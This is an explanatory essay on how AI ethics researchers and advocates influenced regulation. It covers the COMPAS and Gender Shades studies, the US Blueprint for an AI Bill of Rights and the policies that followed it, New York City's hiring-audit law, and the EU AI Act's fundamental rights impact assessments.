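# How the AI ethics community has influenced AI policy and regulation

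## From fairness research to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2016 to 2024

The AI ethics community is a loose network of researchers, campaigners and officials who study the harm that automated systems do now, including discrimination in hiring and lending, surveillance, and decisions that nobody can explain to the people they affect. Its members work in university departments of computer science, law and sociology, at research institutes such as Data & Society and the AI Now Institute in New York, and at civil-rights organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union. They meet at a yearly conference, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), which began in 2018. A different group, the AI safety community, worries mainly about severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Since the mid-2010s the ethics community has tried to turn its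 findings into law. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) was the first full treatment of the community's concerns in Washington. It listed five protections that people should have against automated systems, but it was not legally binding.

Much of the community's work starts from disparate impact, a doctrine in American civil-rights law. Under this doctrine, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody proves intent. The Supreme Court adopted it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about an employer that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. The doctrine fits machine learning because a program that learns from past decisions can disadvantage Black applicants even if its data do not include race. In 2015 the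 computer scientists Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, with three co-authors, turned the doctrine into a statistical test in "Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact". If one can predict a person's race or sex from the other data about them, a program that uses those data can discriminate by proxy. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian later worked on the Blueprint in the White House.

### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

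In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters used a public-records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people who had received a score before trial and matched them by name and birth date to criminal records. A new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, and any score above "low" (5 or more out of 10) counted as a prediction of it. For the 7,214 people with two full years of records, the results came out like this:

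| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Share of higher-risk people who did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found bias based on the two middle rows, while Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS (now equivant), found none based on the last row. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argued that the reporters had ignored the different base rates (the share of each group that reoffends) and that the scores were equally accurate for both races. ProPublica agreed that the base rates differ but stood by its finding, pointing out that COMPAS had put 59 percent of Black defendants in the higher-risk group when 51 percent reoffended, and 35 percent of white defendants when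 39 percent did.

Both sides had calculated correctly, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, and algebra shows how both results could hold. Let *p* be a group's base rate (the share who reoffend), *v* the share of people scored as higher-risk who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders not scored as higher-risk. Then the share of non-reoffenders scored as higher-risk must equal *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*). With Broward County's base rates, a tool with the same *v* (60 percent) and the same *m* (35 percent) for both races would still score 46 percent of Black non-reoffenders as higher-risk, compared with 28 percent of white ones. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a given score means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, the groups' average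 scores cannot be equal both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders, unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal.

The choice between the measures can't be settled mathematically. A judge may care most about how likely someone with a high score is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway. Mathematics also doesn't solve the problem of bad data. COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces most of the bias in COMPAS to rearrest data and concludes that using the tool increases that bias.

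Later work has also complicated ProPublica's findings. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to spur fairness research, but finds that the reporters misapplied their own two-year cutoff, which inflated the base rates of recidivism but hardly changed the error rates. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after COMPAS was introduced. Judges confined fewer people of both races afterwards, but the gap between the races grew, so the results don't clearly support either keeping such tools or abolishing them.

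### Gender Shades

While ProPublica's reporters had studied one tool in one county, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs that anyone could buy and that label a face male or female. Joy Buolamwini, at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, at Microsoft Research, first examined the photographs that developers used to measure face-analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one standard collection and 86.2 percent of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. When the programs were tested on these portraits, error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned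 men. An average over all faces would have hidden this difference, as would separate averages by sex and by skin type.

Critics disputed how to interpret the Gender Shades results. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), researchers mostly from IBM, one of the companies tested, altered the skin tone in photographs and found that skin type by itself had little effect on the result. They suspected that differences in facial structure caused the gap. Even if so, the systems were still least accurate for darker-skinned women. Critics also objected that labelling a face male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is, which is what police want to do. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) supported this objection, finding that a photograph with the wrong gender label was, if anything, less likely to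 produce a false match with another person. Gender Shades is therefore poor evidence about wrongful arrests, though people often cite it that way.

"Actionable Auditing" (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, retested the three products and found that the companies had responded to the original test by cutting error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the original test had left out, misclassified about 31 percent of those women. In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to US police. Those decisions came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so they were only partly due to the research.

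### Three signs of influence

The problem of how much credit to give the community comes up with every rule it has tried to shape. Three signs of influence help in judging this: researchers held office or drafted the text, a provision goes back to one of their proposals, or officials relied on their evidence.

Any of these signs of influence can mislead. A president may appoint researchers because he already agrees with them. A provision may have several earlier sources, and the researchers' proposal may be only the most recent. Officials may cite a study to support a decision they had already made. Nobody can observe what the same government would have done without the researchers, so the case for influence remains circumstantial, though it is stronger when several signs appear together.

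### How the Blueprint came about

In October 2021, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson 2021) proposed that the country spell out what it expects of data-driven technology. Eric Lander, a geneticist, was President Biden's science adviser and directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, was his deputy for science and society. The rights they suggested included a right to know when AI influences a decision about one's civil rights, and freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited. For enforcement, they suggested that the federal government could refuse to buy products that fail to respect these rights, that it could require contractors to comply, or that Congress could pass new laws.

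Over the following year, OSTP held public panels, met companies and advocates, and asked for written comments on biometric technology. The request drew 130 responses and more than 300 participants in two listening sessions. Gebru and Ziad Obermeyer, who had studied racial bias in a healthcare algorithm, spoke on separate panels, and Buolamwini submitted a comment. Microsoft, Palantir, Clearview AI and the US Chamber of Commerce also commented.

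The community's presence is plainest in the drafting team. Nelson led the drafting, the public and interagency review, and the adoption of the text, according to *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, a statement from the Center for American Progress, the think tank she joined afterwards. Venkatasubramanian advised OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022. Friedler, who had co-edited the conference volume in which Gender Shades appeared, was assistant director for data and democracy. The Federal Trade Commission also took on advisers from the community in these years. The Blueprint's drafters did not write it alone. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that agencies talked to OSTP constantly during the drafting and that it took time to make everyone in government comfortable with the text. On his first day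 in office, before the drafting began, Biden had also ordered the whole federal government to pursue racial equity.

The other two signs are present but less consistent. Haven (2022), who directs Data & Society, points out in *How to Read the White House's Blueprint* that the Blueprint cites the institute's work on algorithmic impact assessments and takes up its request to consider harm to whole communities. OSTP's endnotes also cite AI Now's proposal for such assessments. As evidence, OSTP cited Obermeyer's work, which it called "a landmark study", and research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on predictive policing. The endnotes mention neither ProPublica's COMPAS analysis nor Gender Shades, the two most famous studies in the field, though these may have shaped the climate in which officials wrote.

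### One principle, step by step

OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. Under its five principles, automated systems should be safe and effective and should not discriminate. People should have a say over data about them and be free from unchecked surveillance. They should know when a system is in use and why it contributed to an outcome, and they should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a person who can fix mistakes. The principles cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, however simple the technology. Venkatasubramanian defended this scope in Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), arguing that a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in jail before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same.

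Most of the 73 pages form a "technical companion", which turns each principle into steps. Take discrimination. OSTP defined it as unjustified different treatment *or impacts* that disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait, so the logic of disparate impact is in the definition. The companion then follows a system through its life:

- In the design phase, developers should review the data, their history and the groups at risk, and should use data that represent the community where the system will run.
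- They should look for proxies by testing whether attributes in the data correlate with demographic information, and should remove a proxy or at least limit its weight.
- Before and after launch, they should compare results across groups and document any disparity, with a justification for continued use.
- If a disparity could cause meaningful harm, they should compare alternative models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. If nothing works, they should reconsider using the system at all.
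- Independent evaluators should have access, and an impact assessment should go to the public whenever possible.

The test for proxies closely resembles the one that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had published in 2015, though the passage carries no citation. OSTP asked for groups to be compared using "a broad set of measures", including performance by demographic group, parity for subgroups, and calibration. These include both ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures from the COMPAS dispute, which must conflict wherever base rates differ. The companion offers no rule for choosing between them and leaves the developer to justify the choice in writing. That is consistent with the mathematics, but it gives developers little help in deciding when they have done enough.

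### What a non-binding text could do

The first pages of the Blueprint contain a long legal disclaimer. The document "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy." It creates no rights enforceable in court and does not limit the lawful activities of law-enforcement, national-security or intelligence agencies. Haven suspected that agencies that wanted fewer limits had negotiated the wording line by line.

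The Blueprint could neither make a company test anything nor expand an agency's powers. As an example of the limits on those powers, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could act against an employer that used a discriminatory hiring tool but not against the vendor that sold it. The Blueprint could, however, give agencies, state legislatures and companies a common vocabulary and a detailed list of practices to copy. Venkatasubramanian said that agencies had tried parts of the draft on their own problems while OSTP was still writing it.

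Journalists immediately complained that the text was not binding and did not restrain large technology companies. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* adds that the Blueprint relied on self-regulation by firms that profit from opacity. Venkatasubramanian replied that OSTP has no power to make laws or regulations, and that waiting for Congress might have meant no document at all. OSTP does lack those powers, but the op-ed had suggested a ban on federal purchases and conditions for contractors, which the executive branch could have attempted without Congress. The Blueprint imposed neither. Engler thought the approach was sound but the title was a mistake, because "bill of rights" led people to expect a law.

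The critics had the stronger argument on policing. Brookings called the carve-out for law enforcement perhaps the greatest limitation, and Engler called it an enormous gap. OSTP argued in the Blueprint itself that police work involves a balance of interests, that notice might expose sources and methods, and that courts and existing safeguards still apply. It made a similar argument for national security, where agencies have their own AI principles. Venkatasubramanian hardly defended the result. He said police often use such tools during investigations, long before anyone has to present evidence in court, and that there was "very little governance" of them.

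Industry had the opposite fear, that the Blueprint would overreach, and could point to its broad scope. Venkatasubramanian recalled a lot of pushback when OSTP asked about biometrics in terms of their impact instead of using an established definition. People inside government also asked why the drafters were so negative about technology, and he answered that seat belts let people drive faster. The analogy is fair for some of the steps, such as testing before launch, but works less well for the advice to abandon a system whose disparities nobody can reduce, which is the part a vendor would worry about.

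### From "should" to "must"

A year later, some of the Blueprint became binding on the federal government. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, a concern of the AI safety community, and told the Labor Department to write guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies, to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The order lists several such practices and credits them to the Blueprint and a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The budget office issued the rules as memo M-24-10 on 28 March 2024.

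| | Blueprint, 2022 | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Memo M-24-10, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Test for proxies and disparities; reconsider the system if mitigation fails | Assess and mitigate disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination | Test performance across groups in real conditions; stop using the system for decisions if the agency cannot adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination |
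| Consultation | Consult affected communities, above all early on | Consult the public | Consult affected communities and take account of their feedback |
| Notice | Tell people a system is in use and explain outcomes | Give notice of the use of AI | Notify people of adverse decisions that result from AI |
| Human review | Offer an opt-out where appropriate, and timely human help | Give human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions | Offer human review and a possible remedy, and an opt-out where practicable |

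The wording gets firmer from left to right, most clearly on discrimination, where advice to reconsider a system became a duty to stop using it. But the scope narrows. The Blueprint addressed everyone who builds or uses automated systems, while the memo bound only federal agencies in their own use of AI. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Data privacy, one of the Blueprint's five principles, did not become a minimum practice of its own.

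The memo went further than the Blueprint on policing, though. It exempted national-security systems and the intelligence agencies but not ordinary law enforcement, and it presumed that face recognition and the prediction of reoffending affect people's rights. That presumption covered the Justice Department's risk tool for federal prisoners, which OSTP had used in 2022 as an example of racial disparity. The memo did not bind states and counties, so it did not apply to the use of COMPAS in Florida courts.

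The traceable provision is the strongest of the three signs here, since the order names its source. Nelson said that the administration had turned the "blueprint into a foundation", and although she was praising a policy that grew out of her own work, the texts support her claim. The budget office might still have written something similar without the Blueprint, because Congress had separately mandated the standards institute's framework, which covers some of the same ground. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices, obtain an extension or waiver, or stop using the systems. Seven weeks later, a new president took office, and he revoked the order and had the memo replaced.

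## New York City's hiring-audit law, 2020 to 2026

New York City had already passed a law that bound private employers, which neither the Blueprint nor the budget office's memo did. Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers from using certain software in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked, within the past year, whether its results differ by sex and race. The law calls the software an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) and the check a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. Employers hire the auditors under this law, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had audited face-analysis products on their own initiative.

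### How the bill became a rule

Advocates in New York first tried to open the city government's own algorithms to scrutiny, with limited success. In early 2020, City Council member Laurie Cumbo turned to the private sector, sponsoring a bill to make employers disclose and audit the machine-learning tools they use in hiring. The Council enacted it in late 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which licenses businesses and enforces the city's consumer and workplace laws. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources, and that the bias audit was an undefined concept when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

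The department proposed a rule in September 2022, held a hearing in November, revised the text in December and held another hearing in January 2023, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. It postponed the start date twice and issued the final rule in April 2023. It set enforcement to begin on 5 July, according to its page on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) analysed the 46 public comments from the last round. The commenters included 13 civil-society organisations, seven developers of hiring tools, six employment-law firms, four audit firms and three job platforms. Developers and platforms said the law was too broad and onerous. One platform wanted an internal team to replace the independent auditor. A speaker at the department's hearing made a similar request, arguing that a company's own experts know its systems best and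 that the market for outside AI auditors was still young (*Hearing Transcript Automated Employment Decision Tools*). The audit firms, which stood to gain the work, defended independent auditing, and the requirement remained.

Civil-society groups worried, by contrast, that employers would find ways around the law. Data & Society, whose work the Blueprint cites, submitted its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The groups disagreed about whether to revise or scrap the law. One local coalition opposed it because it did not cover software that assigns work or disciplines employees. Labour unions, whose members such software affects, took little part.

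The biggest fight was over which tools the law would cover. It applies only to software used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the department's rule recognises three such cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. If an employer gives an automated score 40 percent of the weight and an interview 60 percent, the law doesn't cover the tool, provided the employer never uses the score to overrule anyone. If the employer instead splits the 60 percent equally between an interview and references, the law does cover it, because the score now has more weight than either.

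Civil-society commenters wanted the department to drop "substantially assist", because employers could use the phrase to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the department did. Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023. Those who knew how the law came about said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Groves and colleagues conclude that the definition became so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt.

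This testimony is not neutral, because people who sell audits would profit from a broader law and some members of the research team had filed comments on the civil-society side. The department also could not delete words that the Council had enacted, though it could have interpreted them more generously. Still, the comments show what each side asked for, and the industry got the scope it requested.

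The community therefore had less influence here than on the Blueprint. Civil-rights advocates had spent years pushing the city to regulate algorithms, which helped make a law possible. But researchers could only comment during the rule-making, and they lost on the point they cared about most. Even the audit's central statistic comes from federal employment guidelines decades older than the field.

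### What employers must do

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must also explain how to ask for another selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant.

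Daily fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The law doesn't make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and note that a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an audit that shows a large gap between Black and white applicants and still lawfully use the tool under it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the department doesn't enforce them and refers such complaints to the city's human-rights commission. There is no public register of audits. The audit covers sex and race but not age or disability, and the duties fall on employers rather than on the tools' vendors, many of whom are outside the city's jurisdiction.

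The law's supporters expected it to work mainly through publicity. Applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and employers would press vendors for fairer tools. But publicity also gives employers a reason to stay silent, because anyone who wants to sue them can use a bad audit as evidence. Federal regulators have offered no protection to employers that publish. An employer that decides its tool is exempt avoids that risk, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

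### The impact ratio

The auditor's main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

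Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. This is only a rule of thumb. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one does not guarantee that a hiring process is lawful. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but not to meet the 0.8 threshold.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio between the two shares is a perfect 1.0, but men could still fill most of the top tenth. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would then interview mostly men.

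Missing data cause a further problem. Suppose another 20 people apply without stating their sex. The auditor leaves them out of the ratio and reports how many there were. To see how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assume that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. If that group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unknown applicants, its true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*), if the tool rejected all of them, and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*), if it selected all of them. For the women in the example, that means a rate between 40/120 and 60/120. Dividing by the men's rate, which the method keeps at 0.5, gives the last row of this table:

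| Who the 20 unknown applicants are | Lowest possible ratio for women | Highest possible ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half are women | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| All are women | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A published ratio of 0.8 could therefore conceal a large gap or no gap at all, with only one applicant in eleven unknown.

### Few audits, and no way to know why

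About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues reported how many employers were visibly following it. They had 155 students, acting as job seekers, search the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers (5 percent) had posted an audit report, and only 13 (3 percent) had posted a notice to applicants.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. If the students found nothing on an employer's website, the employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be keeping its audit private for fear of lawsuits. It might also have sent its notices by email or put the audit on a page that the students missed. Some of these employers would be violating the law and others would not, but nobody outside the company can tell which. Wright and colleagues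 call this "null compliance".

A longer search found more audits. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the others at universities, spent hundreds of hours looking between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, while an industry report found that over 98 percent used software to track applicants. The gap suggests noncompliance, but the same doubt remains because much of that software may fall outside the law's narrow definition.

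### What the published audits contain

Among the 116 audits, 53 percent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while in the earlier search, as Gerchick and colleagues recount, 96 percent of ratios exceeded 0.8. These findings can both be true because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios, and one audit can contain many ratios. Auditors calculate a ratio for each sex, each race and each combination of the two, and Wright and colleagues had 386 ratios from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If every ratio had an independent 4 percent chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56 percent chance of containing at least one low ratio. This calculation is only an illustration, since real ratios are not independent and the two samples differ.

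Neither percentage is strong evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers choose whether to publish, and those with bad results have the most reason not to. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain why the ratios looked so good.

As in the worked example, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown in 83 percent of the audits, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70 percent of ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. The second figure is more realistic, although people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do. Both figures describe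 possibilities that the data cannot rule out, so neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

Some audits barely tested the tool. The rule allows auditors to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports did so. In one case the auditor filled in the applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats real people. The rule also lets employers pool their data. JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue with results so similar that they probably came from the same analysis. An applicant to one of these companies could not tell how much of the data came from that company.

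The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed described similar problems. Vendors held the data but had no duty to share them, and non-disclosure agreements made access harder. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. An auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows with excellent results. Most auditors still liked the law's intent, and some said it had made clients take the fairness of their tools seriously for the first time. One considered the law a poor first attempt, but thought later ones could not improve without it.

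### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt also summarise the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law.

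The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's public hotline. Of their calls about hiring tools, 75 percent never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also rarely know that a tool has assessed them, let alone whether the law covers it. The small number of complaints, which Mayuga had mentioned to the Council in June 2025, is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

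The Comptroller then rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public postings. Nobody fully investigated these potential violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published audits, so the findings do not cover employers that published none.

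The department had taken its list of companies from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU. There was no public register, so the city depended on outside researchers to find even the employers that were trying to comply. The community had lost the argument over the rule's scope, but its evidence influenced which companies the department checked.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better training and closer reviews of audits. It refused to study why complaints were so few, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Limited staff is a fair reason to set priorities, but the department was citing a lack of evidence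 while declining to look for it. The Comptroller found that the department had the power to investigate proactively but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no such power.

### Enforcement since 2026

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The department now has more of the resources that Mayuga said it lacked. Levine told the Council in May that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history, with more posts to come (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*).

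So far the department has focused its new efforts on other laws. Levine's testimony lists $5 million recovered from three delivery apps, a $1.5 million settlement over fast-food workers' schedules, and new or proposed rules on hotel fees, subscriptions and debt collection, but no case or rule concerning Local Law 144. Cunningham and Witt (2026) surveyed local and state rules on AI in employment in August 2026, and the New York City development they singled out was still the Comptroller's audit. No fine under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026.

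That could change, because Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, including Local Law 144, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advised companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. Writing about personalised prices and wages in *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*, Levine (2026) argues that people struggle to organise when a company sees everyone and each of them sees only their own offer. Rejected applicants are in the same position, which is a good reason not to wait for complaints.

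In September 2024, Council Member Nantasha Williams proposed a task force on AI in the civil service, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1066* (2024). The Council passed a revised version in December 2025, and it became law without the mayor's signature as the New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026). The law requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools, including AEDTs, affect the hiring and daily work of municipal employees, and to collect the employees' feedback. The department's report is due within three months of the study's completion, but the law sets no deadline for completing the study. The law also does not require the department to look at private employers, whose applicants Cumbo's bill was meant to protect.

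## Fundamental rights in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act covers uses of AI from exam marking to border control in 27 countries. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, after the European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments sit, had agreed on a text. Rights groups campaigned throughout. Parliament adopted many of their demands, but governments cut several of them back in the final negotiations.

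### A product-safety law that also protects rights

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, sets disclosure rules for systems such as chatbots, and leaves most other systems alone. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan among the high-risk uses. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, check its data for bias, document the system and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The deployer, the body that uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties.

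The AI Act's main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market, although its stated aims include protecting the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to a court. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, argues that the Act pays limited attention to those rights because it is primarily product-safety regulation. The EU regulates toys and lifts in much the same way. Unlike a lift, which is usually as safe in one building as in the next, a program that scores people can be harmless in one office and do severe harm in another, depending on whom the office scores and what its staff do with the result.

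The Commission's proposal put duties on providers and on "users", its name for the organisations now called deployers. It gave people no right to complain to a regulator or demand an explanation when a system scored, filmed or rejected them. In November 2021 more than 100 organisations, led by the Brussels network European Digital Rights (EDRi), published a joint statement asking for both rights. They also wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to publish the result.

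### From a demand to Article 27

That last demand became the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, calls it one of the most contentious elements of the negotiations. Parliament added it to the text in June 2023, and member states contested it in the Council. That September, more than 100 university professors signed an appeal to keep it. The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 kept the assessment but shrank it.

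| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Nobody | Public and private deployers of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance, with the same exception |
| Consulting affected people | No duty | Deployers other than small firms must involve their representatives as far as possible | No duty; the preamble suggests it "where appropriate" |
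| Publication | None | Public authorities and the dominant online platforms publish a summary | Public authorities publish a summary in an EU database, except for policing, migration and border control |
| If the deployer cannot plan how to mitigate the risks | No rule | It must not use the system, and must tell the regulator | Article 27 contains no duty to refrain |

The biggest loss was coverage of the private sector. Hiring is a high-risk use, but Article 27 does not require an assessment from a private employer that uses AI to sort applications. New York's law has gaps, but it at least requires such employers to have their tools tested. Gill-Pedro attributes the narrower scope to the principle that human-rights duties fall primarily on states. This is sound legal theory, but it does little to help a job applicant rejected by a private company's software.

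### How a benefits office would do it

Suppose a city buys software that scores applications for housing benefit and recommends whether to grant them. Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, so this one is high-risk. Before the city first uses it, Article 27 requires staff to write down six things:

1. The process in which they will use the system. Here, a caseworker sees the score once an applicant's documents are complete, and then decides.
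2. How long and how often they will use it, for example on every new application for three years.
3. Who is likely to be affected. That means applicants, but also their children, and groups such as recent migrants or people with irregular earnings.
4. The specific risks of harm to those people, using information that the provider must supply. The software might misread irregular earnings as undeclared income, and a family could lose its home.
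5. How humans will oversee the system, including who may overrule a score.
6. What the city will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible internally and how applicants can complain.

The city then uses a template from the EU's AI Office to send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The city must update the assessment if any of these elements changes. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider made.

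No regulator has to approve the city's assessment. Article 27 does not require the city to compare outcomes between groups, and it sets no level of risk at which the city must abandon the software. Mantelero calls the design of methods for identifying and assessing such risks the "elephant in the room" of the Act. The penalty for skipping the assessment is also uncertain and depends on national law, because the provision that sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover lists deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not the assessment.

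A vendor can also exempt a system on the high-risk list by declaring that it poses no significant risk. New York's law has the same weakness, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. The EU rule is stricter, because the vendor must document its reasoning and register the system, and because a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. The housing software would therefore probably not be exempt.

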